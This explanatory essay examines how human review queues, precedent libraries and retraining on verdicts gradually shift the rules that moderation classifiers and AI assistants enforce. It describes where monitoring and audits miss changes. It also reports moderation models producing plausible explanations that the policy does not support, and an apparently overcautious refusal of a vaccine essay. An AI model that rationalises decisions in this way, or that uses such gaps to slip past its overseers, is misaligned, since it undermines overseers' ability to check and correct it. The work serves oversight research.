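# How human review queues gradually reshape the rules an AI system is held to

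## The parts of a review system and what counts as its policy

Most large AI systems that enforce rules send some cases to people. A social network's software deletes obvious spam on its own and sends doubtful posts to a moderator. The company behind an AI assistant uses software to look for dangerous requests and staff to read the conversations it flags. Cases wait in a review queue, an ordered list from which reviewers take the next one. A reviewer's decision on a case, such as "violates" or "allowed", is called a verdict.

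A verdict settles one case, but companies often reuse it. They retrain the software on past verdicts, keep them as examples for deciding new cases, or rewrite their rules after seeing where reviewers struggled. Over thousands of cases, this can change the system's behavioural policy, which is the set of rules that govern it in practice, whether written down, set by past decisions, or learned by a model. Policy drift is a change of this kind that builds up from verdicts without anyone deciding on it.

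Most of the direct evidence about drift comes from content moderation on online platforms and data labelling for AI training. Review of AI assistants is newer but has much the same stages.

### From a request to a stored verdict

In an invented case, a user says she is writing a crime novel and asks an AI assistant how her burglar would get past a home alarm. The assistant answers in general terms. A classifier, a model trained to sort inputs into categories, then scores the exchange for help with a crime, giving it 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator has set the threshold for human review at 0.5, so the exchange joins the queue.

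In practice, detection combines several methods. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known bad ones. Microsoft's documentation of abuse monitoring for the OpenAI models it hosts also describes a score for patterns of use, based on how often a customer's traffic trips the classifiers, how severe the content is, and whether repeated attempts to get round the safeguards suggest intent. So the "case" that a reviewer opens may be a stretch of an account's history rather than a single message. At Microsoft, an AI model reviews flagged material by default. A person may step in when that model's review falls short of a confidence threshold in a complex case, or when automated review is unavailable.

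The novelist's exchange now reaches a reviewer. The screen may show a suggested answer, such as "likely violation", beside the conversation. Microsoft's reviewers start from the system's classification and either confirm or correct it. At OpenAI, trained staff read the flagged activity in context. They can find a violation or a sign that the user may commit violence, send the case up for more detailed review, or dismiss it as low risk. The reviewer in the example sees nothing a burglar could use and marks the exchange as allowed.

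An auditor may then review a sample of the reviewer's verdicts to score the reviewer, which is called a quality audit. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from TSPA, the professional association for trust and safety staff, describes two direct methods. Auditors can judge a sample of finished cases again, or they can add cases with known answers to the ordinary queue. Companies also learn from appeals, but these mostly expose false positives, where the company acts against something the policy permits. Appeals seldom reveal false negatives, where the company fails to act on something the policy prohibits, because a user who got away with a violation has no reason to complain.

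The last part of a review system is storage, and companies differ in whether they use the stored material for training. Meta has said in its transparency reports under EU law that reviewers label content they find in violation, and that the labelled content joins the data for training and refining its models (cited in Vargas Penagos, 2025, *Platforms on the hook?*). This is retraining in the ordinary sense of fitting a model again with newly decided cases among its examples. Anthropic lists conversations flagged for violating its usage policy among the sources of its training data, and an archived version of its *Privacy Policy* mentions training models for its own trust and safety team on conversations flagged for review. People also read ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models, according to leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). Microsoft, by contrast, states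 that it does not train foundation models on customers' prompts without permission, and that it does not use material in its automated reviews for training.

The Meta statement is the clearest of these because it covers the reviewer's verdict as well as the conversation. For AI assistants, the public record shows that some models are trained on flagged conversations. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that the training data often includes reviewers' verdicts too.

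### An escalation ladder at Meta

On 16 May 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan posted a Facebook video of a speech a politician had given to parliament the day before. He said conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged". He compared this to a myth in which ancient Egyptians sacrificed people to calm the Nile, and included himself among those who deserved to be hanged.

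The Oversight Board, a semi-external body of experts that reviews some of Meta's decisions, gives the history of the case in *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). Between June and September 2023, Meta's automated systems flagged the video 45 times as a possible violation. Two of those reports reached front-line reviewers. The first reviewer found no violation, but the second found that the video broke the rules on violence and incitement. The outlet was in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives certain accounts an extra round of review, so the video stayed up while it waited for that review. Meta then escalated the case to its policy and subject specialists, who found no violation. Escalation means sending a case from the automated system, or from a junior reviewer, to a person with more authority. Meta referred the case to the Board as a difficult one, and in April 2024 the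 Board agreed that the video should stay up.

Two trained reviewers applied the same rules to the same ten-minute video and disagreed. If the outlet had not been in cross-check, the later verdict would probably have stood, at least until somebody appealed.

The specialists' reasons matter too. Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) gives three grounds for leaving the video up. The outlet was raising awareness of the speech, not endorsing it; the talk of hanging was hyperbole and probably not a real threat; and even if both points failed, the video was newsworthy enough to keep. Any one of these would be enough, but a stored verdict of "non-violating" does not show which one decided the case. A model trained on that label might learn that news outlets may report calls for violence, or it might learn the much looser rule that calls to hang officials are allowed.

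### Severity and the cut-off

Changes of policy are easier to describe if we picture every case on a line from harmless to severe, with the policy as a cut-off on that line. A case of severity *s* violates the policy when *s* ≥ *c*, where *c* is the cut-off, and is allowed otherwise.

Some operators separate the grading of content from the cut-off for flagging it. Microsoft grades content in four harm categories (hate, sexual, violence and self-harm) at four levels (safe, low, medium and high), and the customer picks the level at which flagging starts. At the medium setting, the filter flags a graphic threat but not a mildly violent scene from a novel. If the customer changes the setting to low, the filter flags both, though their grades haven't changed.

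Suppose the cut-off for a violation moves from 6 to 7 on a ten-point scale. Cases between 6 and 7 change from "violates" to "allowed", and all other outcomes stay the same. How much this matters depends on how many cases fall in that range. A check made up only of glaring violations and obviously innocent requests would show no change.

The cut-off is separate from the threshold for human review. In the novelist's case, the review threshold of 0.5 determined who would look at the exchange, while the policy determines what the reviewer should conclude. An operator that raises the review threshold to save money changes which cases people see without changing the rule, though seeing different cases can affect the rule later.

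*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares two cut-offs for toxicity on the same 1,251,487 reader comments from online news articles. When the language model Haiku flagged whatever it considered toxic, it flagged 22.3% of the comments, including 65.1% of those that the human labels marked as toxic and 18.8% of the rest. These figures imply that the human labels marked only about 7.5% of the comments as toxic, so Haiku flagged roughly three times as many. The study also ran labellers at a matched rate, where they flag exactly as many comments as the human labels do. This removes the difference in strictness and leaves the disagreement about which comments are worse.

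Haiku and the human raters often disagreed about the order. If they had ranked the comments in the same order, a stricter Haiku would have caught everything the raters flagged and more, but it missed about a third of what they flagged. The single line is therefore a simplification. The Pakistani video also fits it poorly, because a call to hang two hundred people looks severe by any measure, yet the video was allowed because of who posted it and why. Such context can be counted as part of severity or treated as an exception to the scale. Either way, the single line is good enough for judging whether a policy has become stricter or looser, but less good for detecting a change in what reviewers count as severe.

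### Text, decided cases and learned boundary

Ask a company for its policy and it will produce a document. That document is one of three things that could claim the name.

The written text is the easiest part to inspect, but it may exist in more than one version. When the Pakistani outlet posted its video, the exception for awareness-raising appeared only in Meta's internal guidance to reviewers. Users could not have learned of it from the public rules until Meta added it there on 6 December 2023.

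A review system also has a stock of decided cases, and a precedent library is a store of such cases that the system consults to decide new ones. The Oversight Board does something similar by hand. Its decision on the Pakistani video lists nine of its earlier decisions as precedents. The Board distinguishes the video from one of these, about a Cambodian prime minister, partly because the Pakistani speaker named no specific targets.

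The third form is the unwritten boundary that a trained model has learned. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts traditional classifiers, which infer the boundary from many labelled examples, with the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which read a developer's written policy each time they judge a case. The developer can therefore move the boundary by editing the text. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplies ready-made safety policies as prompts for these models.

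Learned boundaries are still useful even when a model can read the policy itself. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can judge content more accurately, and that reasoning from the text can take a lot of time and computing power. A model that reads the policy also has to interpret it, and it learns how to do that in training too.

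The three forms can differ from one another. In an earlier case about a news report on the Taliban, the Oversight Board found that Meta's rules allowed such reporting, yet two reviewers had both judged the post a violation. The Board took this as a sign that reviewers did not understand how the ban on praise and the allowance for reporting fitted together. Had Meta checked only whether the reviewers agreed, it would have found no error. A classifier trained on many verdicts like theirs would treat reporting on the Taliban as forbidden, even though the written rules still allowed it.

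When the forms of a policy conflict, the behavioural policy is the one that decides live cases. If software blocks a request and no person reviews it, the software's learned boundary is the rule applied to the user, even if the written policy differs.

### Drift, revision and correction

Many policy changes are deliberate revisions, in which somebody with authority chooses a new rule, rather than drift. Meta made one in December 2023, in line with an Oversight Board recommendation. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced tighter limits on what ChatGPT will tell users about weapons and past mass attacks, including less practical weapons information for under-18s. People who dislike such a change can see who made it and argue with them.

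A correction brings practice back in line with an unchanged rule. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, for example, commits the company to reversing its action when a user's appeal succeeds. Meta describes a weekly review of enforcement problems in which the remedy depends on the problem. If the rules fail to cover some kind of harmful content, Meta works with outside experts to rewrite them, which changes what it intends to prohibit. The other remedies improve enforcement of the existing rules: Meta updates its internal list of slurs and trains reviewers if the list has a gap, and it works on the classifier if its software misreads an image and its caption together.

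Drift happens without any such decision. TSPA mentions a training update that fails to reach one office, whose reviewers then all make the same mistake. If that office's verdicts go into the training data, the classifier shifts part of the way back towards the old rule for users everywhere. Similarly, reviewers of an AI assistant might see so many harmless requests from novelists that they begin to approve anything with a fictional frame. Each verdict looks defensible, but after enough of them the assistant has an exemption for fiction that isn't written in any document.

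Gradual change can be hard to distinguish from deliberate revision. OpenAI says that it adjusts its review processes and escalation criteria in response to observed usage, with special attention to hard cases. Each adjustment is a decision, but a series of them could still produce a policy that no one would have chosen at the outset.

One way to tell whether such a change is a revision or drift is to ask whether the people responsible for the policy would endorse it after seeing its effect on a representative sample of cases. This means sampling from everything the system handles, deciding each case under both the old policy and the new, and showing those people the cases where the verdicts differ and how common they are. They can openly adopt a change they approve of as a revision, but a change they reject is drift and needs to be undone.

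The review queue doesn't reflect the full mix of conversations, so the sample has to be representative. But harm is rare, and a random sample would contain very few borderline cases. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) handles a similar problem by oversampling flagged conversations. For each category of harm, it takes 200 conversations flagged by an automated pipeline and 1,000 unflagged ones. It then weights the results to match the real proportions of the two groups and reports disagreements per thousand conversations.

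The weighting can change the answer a lot. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that flagged conversations are 1% of traffic, and that the old and new policies differ on 40 of the 200 flagged conversations and 5 of the 1,000 others. The raw rate is 45 in 1,200, or about 38 per thousand. The weighted rate is 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 7 per thousand, and most of those 7 are conversations that no reviewer would have seen.

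A weakness of the test is that people who have lived with a changed policy for a year may endorse it because they are used to it. It helps to have them judge the cases before telling them which verdict is old and which is new.

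## How reviewers' decisions become policy

Reviewers' verdicts can change a policy in each of its three forms: the written text, the collection of past decisions, and the boundary a model has learned. The forms differ in how many verdicts it takes to change them and how easily anyone could notice the change.

### Rewriting the text

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a way to write content policies with the help of GPT-4, then the company's strongest model. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small set of examples, called the golden set, according to it. GPT-4 reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for the ambiguity that caused the difference and clarify the wording. They repeat the labelling and editing until they are satisfied with the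 policy. OpenAI said this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. A company can then fine-tune a much smaller model (train it further) on GPT-4's labels, so that the policy can be applied to large volumes of content.

The weak point is the stopping rule. The experts stop when they are satisfied, which they judge from the list of disagreements on the golden set. In practice, they stop when GPT-4 agrees with them on that set, which is little evidence of how it would handle cases nobody thought to include.

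Suppose a golden set for a rule on burglary has 100 requests, and GPT-4's labels differ from the experts' on three, all from novelists whom GPT-4 would refuse. The experts add a sentence saying that requests for fiction do not count as planning a crime. GPT-4's labels now match on all 100, and the experts stop editing the rule. But none of the 100 requests came from a user who wants a working method for disabling a particular alarm "for my character". The new sentence lets that user through too, although the experts never decided to allow such requests.

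Even on a fresh random sample, 100 matches out of 100 would be consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3% (at 95% confidence). The experts picked the examples in the golden set and then edited the text until it fitted them, so the sample is neither fresh nor random and the true rate could be much higher. The usual remedy in machine learning is a second labelled set that the editors don't see until they have finished, but OpenAI's published steps do not include one.

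Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, test the wording in a different way. CoPE is a small model that reads whatever policy it receives and labels content accordingly, and its makers needed policies with as little ambiguity as possible to train it. (Dave Willner, one of the two lead authors, also appears in the acknowledgements of OpenAI's 2023 post.) Their method, which they call Binocular Labeling, works like this:

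1. A person drafts the policy.
2. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrites the draft in different words with the same meaning, and a person tidies the result.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels the same posts under each wording.
4. People set aside every post where the two labels match. They read only the mismatches and decide which label is more faithful to the original draft.
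5. They revise the draft and start again, until the labels under the two wordings reach an F1 score above 0.9.

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of posts flagged under the first wording that are also flagged under the second) with recall (the share flagged under the second that are also flagged under the first). If each wording flags 100 posts out of 1,000 and 90 of those are the same, F1 is 0.9. Each wording then flags 10 posts that the other doesn't, so the outcome for 20 posts depends only on the wording. That is just 2% of all the posts, but it equals 20% of the number each wording flags.

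Comparing one tool's labels under two wordings of a rule is a better test of ambiguity than a golden set, since it uses posts that no expert has picked to illustrate the rule. But if the tool misapplies both wordings in the same way, the labels match and nobody checks them.

A clear rule can still be the wrong rule. To explain what they mean by ambiguity, Chakrabarti and colleagues contrast a vague ban on "offensive content about protected groups" with a precise ban on calls for violence against members of listed groups. The precise ban is easier to apply, but it allows many insults that readers would expect the vague one to cover. A team that edits rules to get reviewers to agree will be tempted to make this kind of swap, and may record it as a clarification.

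Some verdicts are never written into the policy. After the last round of edits, Chakrabarti and colleagues had people use "their expert discretion" to settle the remaining edge cases, and those labels went into CoPE's training data. The model may therefore have learned judgments that the policy doesn't spell out.

Rewriting the rules is still the easiest of the three routes to track. An edit has a date and usually an author, and anyone with both versions can compare them line by line. The edit's effect is harder to see, because someone has to apply the old and new wording to the same cases, including ones the editors didn't have in mind.

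### Adding and relabelling precedents

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a moderation system designed by researchers at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social app RedNote. CaseLaw keeps its policy almost entirely in decided cases. Moderators change what it enforces by editing the stored cases rather than the models.

A model called NoteCap reduces each new post to a structured summary of its core claim, topic, subtopic, and style of expression, along with a few suspicious passages copied word for word. Another model turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The system then finds the 16 nearest cases in a library of 40,000.

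Each of those 16 stored cases has a label and its own similarity threshold. Case *i* counts toward its label only if its similarity to the new post, *sᵢ*, is at least its threshold, τ*ᵢ*. The system picks the label with the most qualifying cases and breaks ties by choosing the label whose qualifying cases are more similar to the post on average. It sends the post to a human reviewer if no case reaches its threshold or if the averages are also tied.

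The thresholds differ because some cases are better guides than others. An openly abusive post is a good guide to anything resembling it, but a sarcastic one may resemble many harmless posts, so it gets a higher threshold and is used to judge only close matches. The researchers set each threshold by checking how many violations it helps catch in a validation set and how many safe posts it wrongly flags.

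An invented example shows how much one case can matter. The library covers hostility between men and women and uses four labels, from safe to high-risk. A woman posts that her ex-husband never did any housework and asks whether all men are like that. To keep the example short, the system retrieves six cases instead of 16.

| Stored case | Similarity | Threshold | Votes? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
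| A. Complaint about one lazy boyfriend | 0.91 | 0.85 | Yes | Mid-risk |
| B. Advice on sharing chores | 0.89 | 0.80 | Yes | Safe |
| C. "Husbands are all freeloaders" | 0.87 | 0.84 | Yes | Mid-risk |
| D. Wedding row blamed on men in general | 0.85 | 0.82 | Yes | Mid-risk |
| E. One couple's account of a divorce | 0.83 | 0.78 | Yes | Safe |
| F. Sarcastic attack on married men | 0.82 | 0.90 | No | High-risk |

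Mid-risk wins by three votes to two. A moderator then reviews case A again, decides that it concerns one man rather than men in general, and relabels it safe. The vote becomes three to two for safe, so the woman's post changes category even though nobody has reread it. The same happens to every other post near case A where mid-risk led safe by one vote.

Moving one case from the winning label to the runner-up changes the gap by two votes. A lead of one flips, a lead of two becomes a tie, and a lead of ten shrinks to eight. A single bad relabelling can therefore do damage only in the contested parts of the library, which is where the borderline posts are.

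Moderators can also change the policy by adjusting a threshold, which is easier to overlook. Lowering case F's threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 would give it a vote on the woman's post without changing anybody's verdict. Lu and colleagues include recalibrating thresholds among the ways to update a policy. The versioned records they describe cover revised labels and lists of affected cases, and would need to cover thresholds too.

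Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases in five rounds. In each round, a random 10% of the labels went through a double-blind second review, and the batch passed only if agreement exceeded 95%. The library then grows from live traffic. Decided posts go into a separate log, and moderators occasionally audit a sample. If at least 95% of the sampled labels match the moderators' own judgments, the batch can be added to the library.

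That standard is fairly strict, but it still allows many disputed precedents. In a library of 40,000 cases that only just met it, moderators would contest around 2,000 labels. Also, when a post is decided automatically, the label in the log is presumably the system's own. If so, most new precedents would be the system's decisions, added in bulk on the basis of a sample, and each would count as much as a case that a senior moderator had labelled by hand.

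Human verdicts matter most where the library has no similar cases. Suppose a new kind of post appears, no stored case reaches its threshold, and a reviewer marks the post as safe. If that verdict enters the library, it will be the only one eligible to vote on the next similar post, which will therefore pass. A single reviewer will then have set the rule for a new topic, at least until other cases arrive.

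Even correct verdicts can move the boundary. Lu and colleagues kept the library at 40,000 cases and varied how many carried each label. The average F1 score fell from 83.8% when the labels were balanced to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest. The lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Near-duplicates did similar harm, lowering F1 to 69.5% when three-quarters of the cases had a close copy. A burst of almost identical posts, all correctly labelled, could therefore outweigh older, similar precedents. The 95% audit would not catch this because it checks only whether labels are correct. Lu and colleagues recommend balancing admissions across labels and favouring cases that differ from those already in the library.

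The method works very well for deliberate policy revisions. Industry content-safety experts simulated one by writing four exemptions, including one for factual discussion of a particular individual. The revised policy changed the correct label for 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. After the affected precedents were relabelled, CaseLaw's average precision went from 84.6% to 82.9% and its recall from 83.9% to 82.8%, so its decisions matched the new policy almost as well as they had matched the old one. A fine-tuned model's precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1% in the same comparison.

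The main test of CaseLaw covers one subject on one Chinese platform. But CaseLaw also averaged about 90% precision and recall on CoPro, a public collection of unsafe prompts and safe rewrites of them, so the mechanism isn't limited to social media posts. A company could use it to screen requests to an AI assistant, and the rules could drift there in the same ways.

For any post, an auditor of such a library can look up the cases whose labels were counted as votes, along with the stored reasons for those labels. But the auditor can't read the rule, because nobody has written it down. A shift from "no generalising about men" to "some generalising about men is fine" would appear only as a few hundred changed labels, each with a sensible reason attached.

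### Retraining on verdicts

The change in the rules is even harder to see when a model is trained on reviewers' verdicts, because the verdicts' effects are spread across its numerical weights. The number of verdicts needed depends on the training method and has fallen sharply.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta gets its expert labels. Policy makers define the standard by labeling a few hundred representative examples, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers. The reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week, often with several rounds of review and correction that each add weeks. Going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

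The traditional way to use such labels is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model sees a case with its correct answer and adjusts towards that answer. The alternative in the study is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a case, each time reading the policy and the case, writing out its reasoning and giving a verdict. Training scores each attempt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. On three moderation tasks from Meta's products, models trained this way on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models fine-tuned on tens of thousands.

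Each verdict can carry more weight when the training set is smaller. One label's share of a set of 300 is a hundred times its share of a set of 30,000. If a single reviewer with an unusual reading of the rule supplied 30 labels, they would make up 10% of the smaller set but only 0.1% of the larger one.

The scoring formula compares the model's attempts at each case with one another. An attempt with reward *R* gets an advantage of (*R* − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a borderline case, and six answer "violates" and two answer "allowed". This example counts only the part of the reward that depends on the verdict, which is 1 for a match and 0 for a miss.

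If the reviewer's verdict is "violates", μ is 0.75 and σ is about 0.43. The six matching attempts get an advantage of about +0.58 each and the other two get −1.73, so training reinforces the answer the model already gave most often. If the reviewer says "allowed", the signs reverse and the two get +1.73 each while the six get −0.58, so one person's decision on one case determines which answer training reinforces. When all eight attempts agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from either verdict.

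So the model learns from the cases it answers inconsistently. Liu and colleagues tested this by having a model try each of 677 examples six times and picking out the 61 where its answers disagreed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677 and 0.79 for the 566 that the model always got right. (The subsets they report add up to slightly more than 677, but this doesn't affect the comparison.) They tested only one task and one 8-billion-parameter model, so 61 may not be typical. Still, the cases a model answers inconsistently are likely to include many that reviewers disagree about, and a training set chosen this way concentrates on them.

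A stray verdict may matter less than these shares imply. The prompt includes the policy text, so a verdict that contradicts the policy also conflicts with what the model reads. In the full version of the method, matching the verdict is only one of four equally weighted parts of the reward. The others are format, length and the quality of the reasoning, which another AI model or a human annotator scores against a rubric. Policy makers can also check every one of a few hundred labels, which nobody can do with 30,000. Liu and colleagues did not add wrong labels to test how far the model would follow them, so the extra influence of each verdict is an inference, though the arithmetic strongly supports it.

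Large sets of old verdicts create a different problem, because they make a model harder to change. When the researchers first fine-tuned a model on tens of thousands of examples, later reinforcement learning on a few hundred added little. They think the earlier training had anchored the model to the patterns it had learned. If a company rewrites its rule and trains such a model on a few hundred new verdicts, the model may keep applying the old rule.

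A model's explanations may not reveal what it has learned. In the study, when the reward depended mainly on the final label, models that had first been fine-tuned increasingly produced plausible explanations to fit the correct label, even where the policy in the prompt did not support them. The extra rewards for sound reasoning were partly meant to counter this. If the reviewers' verdicts had departed from the written policy, such a model could enforce the reviewers' version while citing the written one. Someone would have to test the model's decisions and disregard its explanations to find the change.

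### How AI developers revise their rules for assistants

The makers of AI assistants also publish documents that set out how their models should behave, and they train the models on them. OpenAI first released its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models.

These documents are only loosely connected to the review queue. A reviewer of flagged conversations usually decides whether a user broke the usage policy, which at OpenAI is separate from the Model Spec, the document that covers what the assistant should say. A verdict that the novelist did nothing wrong doesn't settle whether the assistant's answer was too detailed. Hard cases can still lead to changes in the Spec, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the best account of how. Most updates come from public feedback on edge cases and failures, problems that staff notice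 in development and testing (including passages that reasonable people read differently), changes in safety policy, and new products. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a broad group from across the company approves the final text.

OpenAI compares this to a constitution and case law, since no founding text can anticipate every case. The Spec also includes something like precedents, in the form of short examples of good and bad answers to hard prompts. In one example, a user asks for a tobacco company's business plan, and the assistant should write it without moralizing.

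Training sometimes teaches a model behaviour that conflicts with OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI says it treats this as a serious bug and fixes it by adjusting either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec may well be right if the model has stumbled on a better answer, but it could also make drift official. If training on many small verdicts has made an assistant more permissive about fiction, and staff then amend the Spec to match, the conflict disappears and the new rule has proper approval. The amendment counts as a real revision only if the people approving it saw how many conversations it affects.

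OpenAI has documented one way that people's judgments on hard cases can lead to changes in its Model Spec. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from many countries each ranked four possible answers to contentious prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and it agreed with people about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. In one version of the process, a reasoning model then studied the disagreements, proposed edits to the Spec, and kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In another, a researcher read the responses and proposed the edits.

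The automated version resembles the GPT-4 procedure of 2023 on a larger scale and shares its weakness, since an edit survives if it improves agreement on prompts that OpenAI selected in advance. The results also depend on which model interprets the Spec. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It acknowledges all of these limits. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest, partly because a person ranking single answers has no reason to think about, for example, political manipulation at scale.

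The outcome is only faintly visible in the change log. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for September 2025 mention several improvements based on this public input, alongside much larger changes such as new principles for agents that act on a user's behalf. OpenAI expanded the section on self-harm in October 2025 to cover signs of delusion and mania, then added a section on users under 18 in December and guidance on false premises in August 2026. It keeps the Spec's source in a public repository, so anyone can compare versions word by word. The notes describe what changed and often the general aim, but they rarely identify the cases that prompted the change.

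Anthropic replaced its earlier constitution in January 2026, partly because Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to situations they didn't mention, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The new text relies more on explanation and broad principle. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models must generalise, not "mechanically follow specific rules", to use good judgment in new situations. During training, Claude uses the document to criticise and revise its own answers. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic also uses it to generate training data and rank responses. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks external reviewers for their feedback and lists several Claude models among its authors.

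Broad principles make changes in policy harder to trace. When a hard case exposes a gap in a set of specific rules, someone has to amend the text, and the amendments form a record. A principle such as "weigh the benefits of creative work against the risk of harm" can cover a thousand hard cases with no change to its wording, but how the model applies it may still change. More of the policy is therefore in the boundary the model has learned, where change is hardest to see. Anthropic may be right that models generalise better from broad principles, but it then has to rely more on testing behaviour and less on comparing texts.

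Researchers have begun to test such documents with invented conflicts. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) paired values from a list of 3,307 and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflict. One request was for an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson. Twelve leading models answered over 300,000 such requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers treated a request as contentious if its scores varied widely.

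Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec to find out whether contentious requests exposed faults in its rules. Three AI judges voted on each answer. All five models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of the requests where OpenAI's models disagreed most. When widely different answers all break the rules, the rules may be impossible to satisfy. The researchers found contradictions in the rules, for example between assuming good intentions and refusing to provide risky information.

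The judges often disagreed too. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of the answers, compared with 35.5% for OpenAI's o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect, was 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a home science course without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the course because it contained nothing false, while another rejected it because the omissions were misleading. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to find clauses that need a definition or an example. Because judges disagree, a developer who tests an edit to the rules with a single AI judge is partly testing that judge's reading of them.

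Agreement among models can be as revealing as disagreement. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the Spec's instruction to present views from across the spectrum of opinion, though one could reply that the Spec also calls for factual accuracy. Either way, the models consistently applied a rule about vaccines that isn't in the text, and by the definition used here that rule was part of their behavioural policy.

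Unlike a review queue, invented conflicts can cover cases that no user has yet sent and no classifier has flagged, but they don't show how often a conflict comes up in real use. OpenAI has since released its own test suite with the March 2026 account, using a small number of scenarios to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. The suite helps the company find where its models' behavior differs from the text, but the results don't settle whether to change the models or the text.

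The public record covers the wording of these documents fairly well, along with the general sources of revisions and, at OpenAI, who approves them. But there seems to be no published case in which an outsider can trace a changed sentence in the Model Spec or the constitution back to a reviewer's decision on a flagged conversation. OpenAI also states that the Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions. If reviewers apply those distinctions, as Meta's reviewers applied an awareness-raising exception that existed only in internal guidance, their decisions could change the rules for an assistant without changing the public text.

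## Which cases reach the reviewers

Reviewers can change a policy only through the cases they see, and they see very few. In the spring of 2023, Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer (figures cited in Lykouris and Weng, 2024, *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*). Software and users choose which posts reviewers judge. If that selection is skewed, a model trained on the verdicts can learn the wrong rule even when every verdict is right.

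### How a queue fills

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook's review queues worked at the time. A review job began when a user reported something, a classifier flagged it, or an existing job led to new ones. If a user reported a whole page, the system might create separate jobs for individual posts on it. Two users who reported the same post at different times created two jobs. A group of people who disliked a page could therefore put a lot of its content in front of reviewers, even if it was no worse than content elsewhere. Appeals add more cases.

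Platforms commonly set two thresholds for cases that come from classifiers. As Lykouris and Weng explain, the software removes a post if its expected harm is above the upper threshold, leaves it up if the expected harm is below the lower one, and sends everything in between to people. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9, for example, a post that scores 0.1 or 0.95 gets no human review unless somebody reports it or appeals. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, since they are most likely to change the outcome where the software is unsure.

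The order of the queue matters too, because a post at the back may never get a verdict. In *How Meta prioritizes content for review*, Meta (2024) lists three main factors: how severe the potential harm is, how quickly people are sharing the content, and how likely it is to break the rules. Severity and speed of sharing are good reasons to review a post sooner, but they have little to do with whether the rule is clear about that post. A borderline insult seen by twelve people will probably wait behind one that is going viral, so most verdicts on insults will concern posts with large audiences.

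Meta says it uses every reviewer's decision to train its technology. Its reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on user reports, many of them about mild or plainly harmless posts, and Meta found that many of the resulting decisions did little to improve its software. The newer queue, which is ranked by likely harm, addresses that problem. But the old queue may have been better for training in one way, because it included more harmless posts that had annoyed somebody.

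People's share of the work is now shrinking. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) describes a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement". People will still write the policies, train and test the models, and make the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as the final ruling on an appeal against a disabled account. Users can still report and appeal. Meta says it will switch to an AI system only after the system has consistently outperformed existing methods in tests, including a comparison with its most experienced reviewers.

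Early results suggest that the older queues missed a lot. One AI system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%. The change will probably make enforcement more accurate, at least at first. But new human decisions will come from fewer and more unusual cases, such as disputes over closed accounts, which are a poor guide to the rule for ordinary posts.

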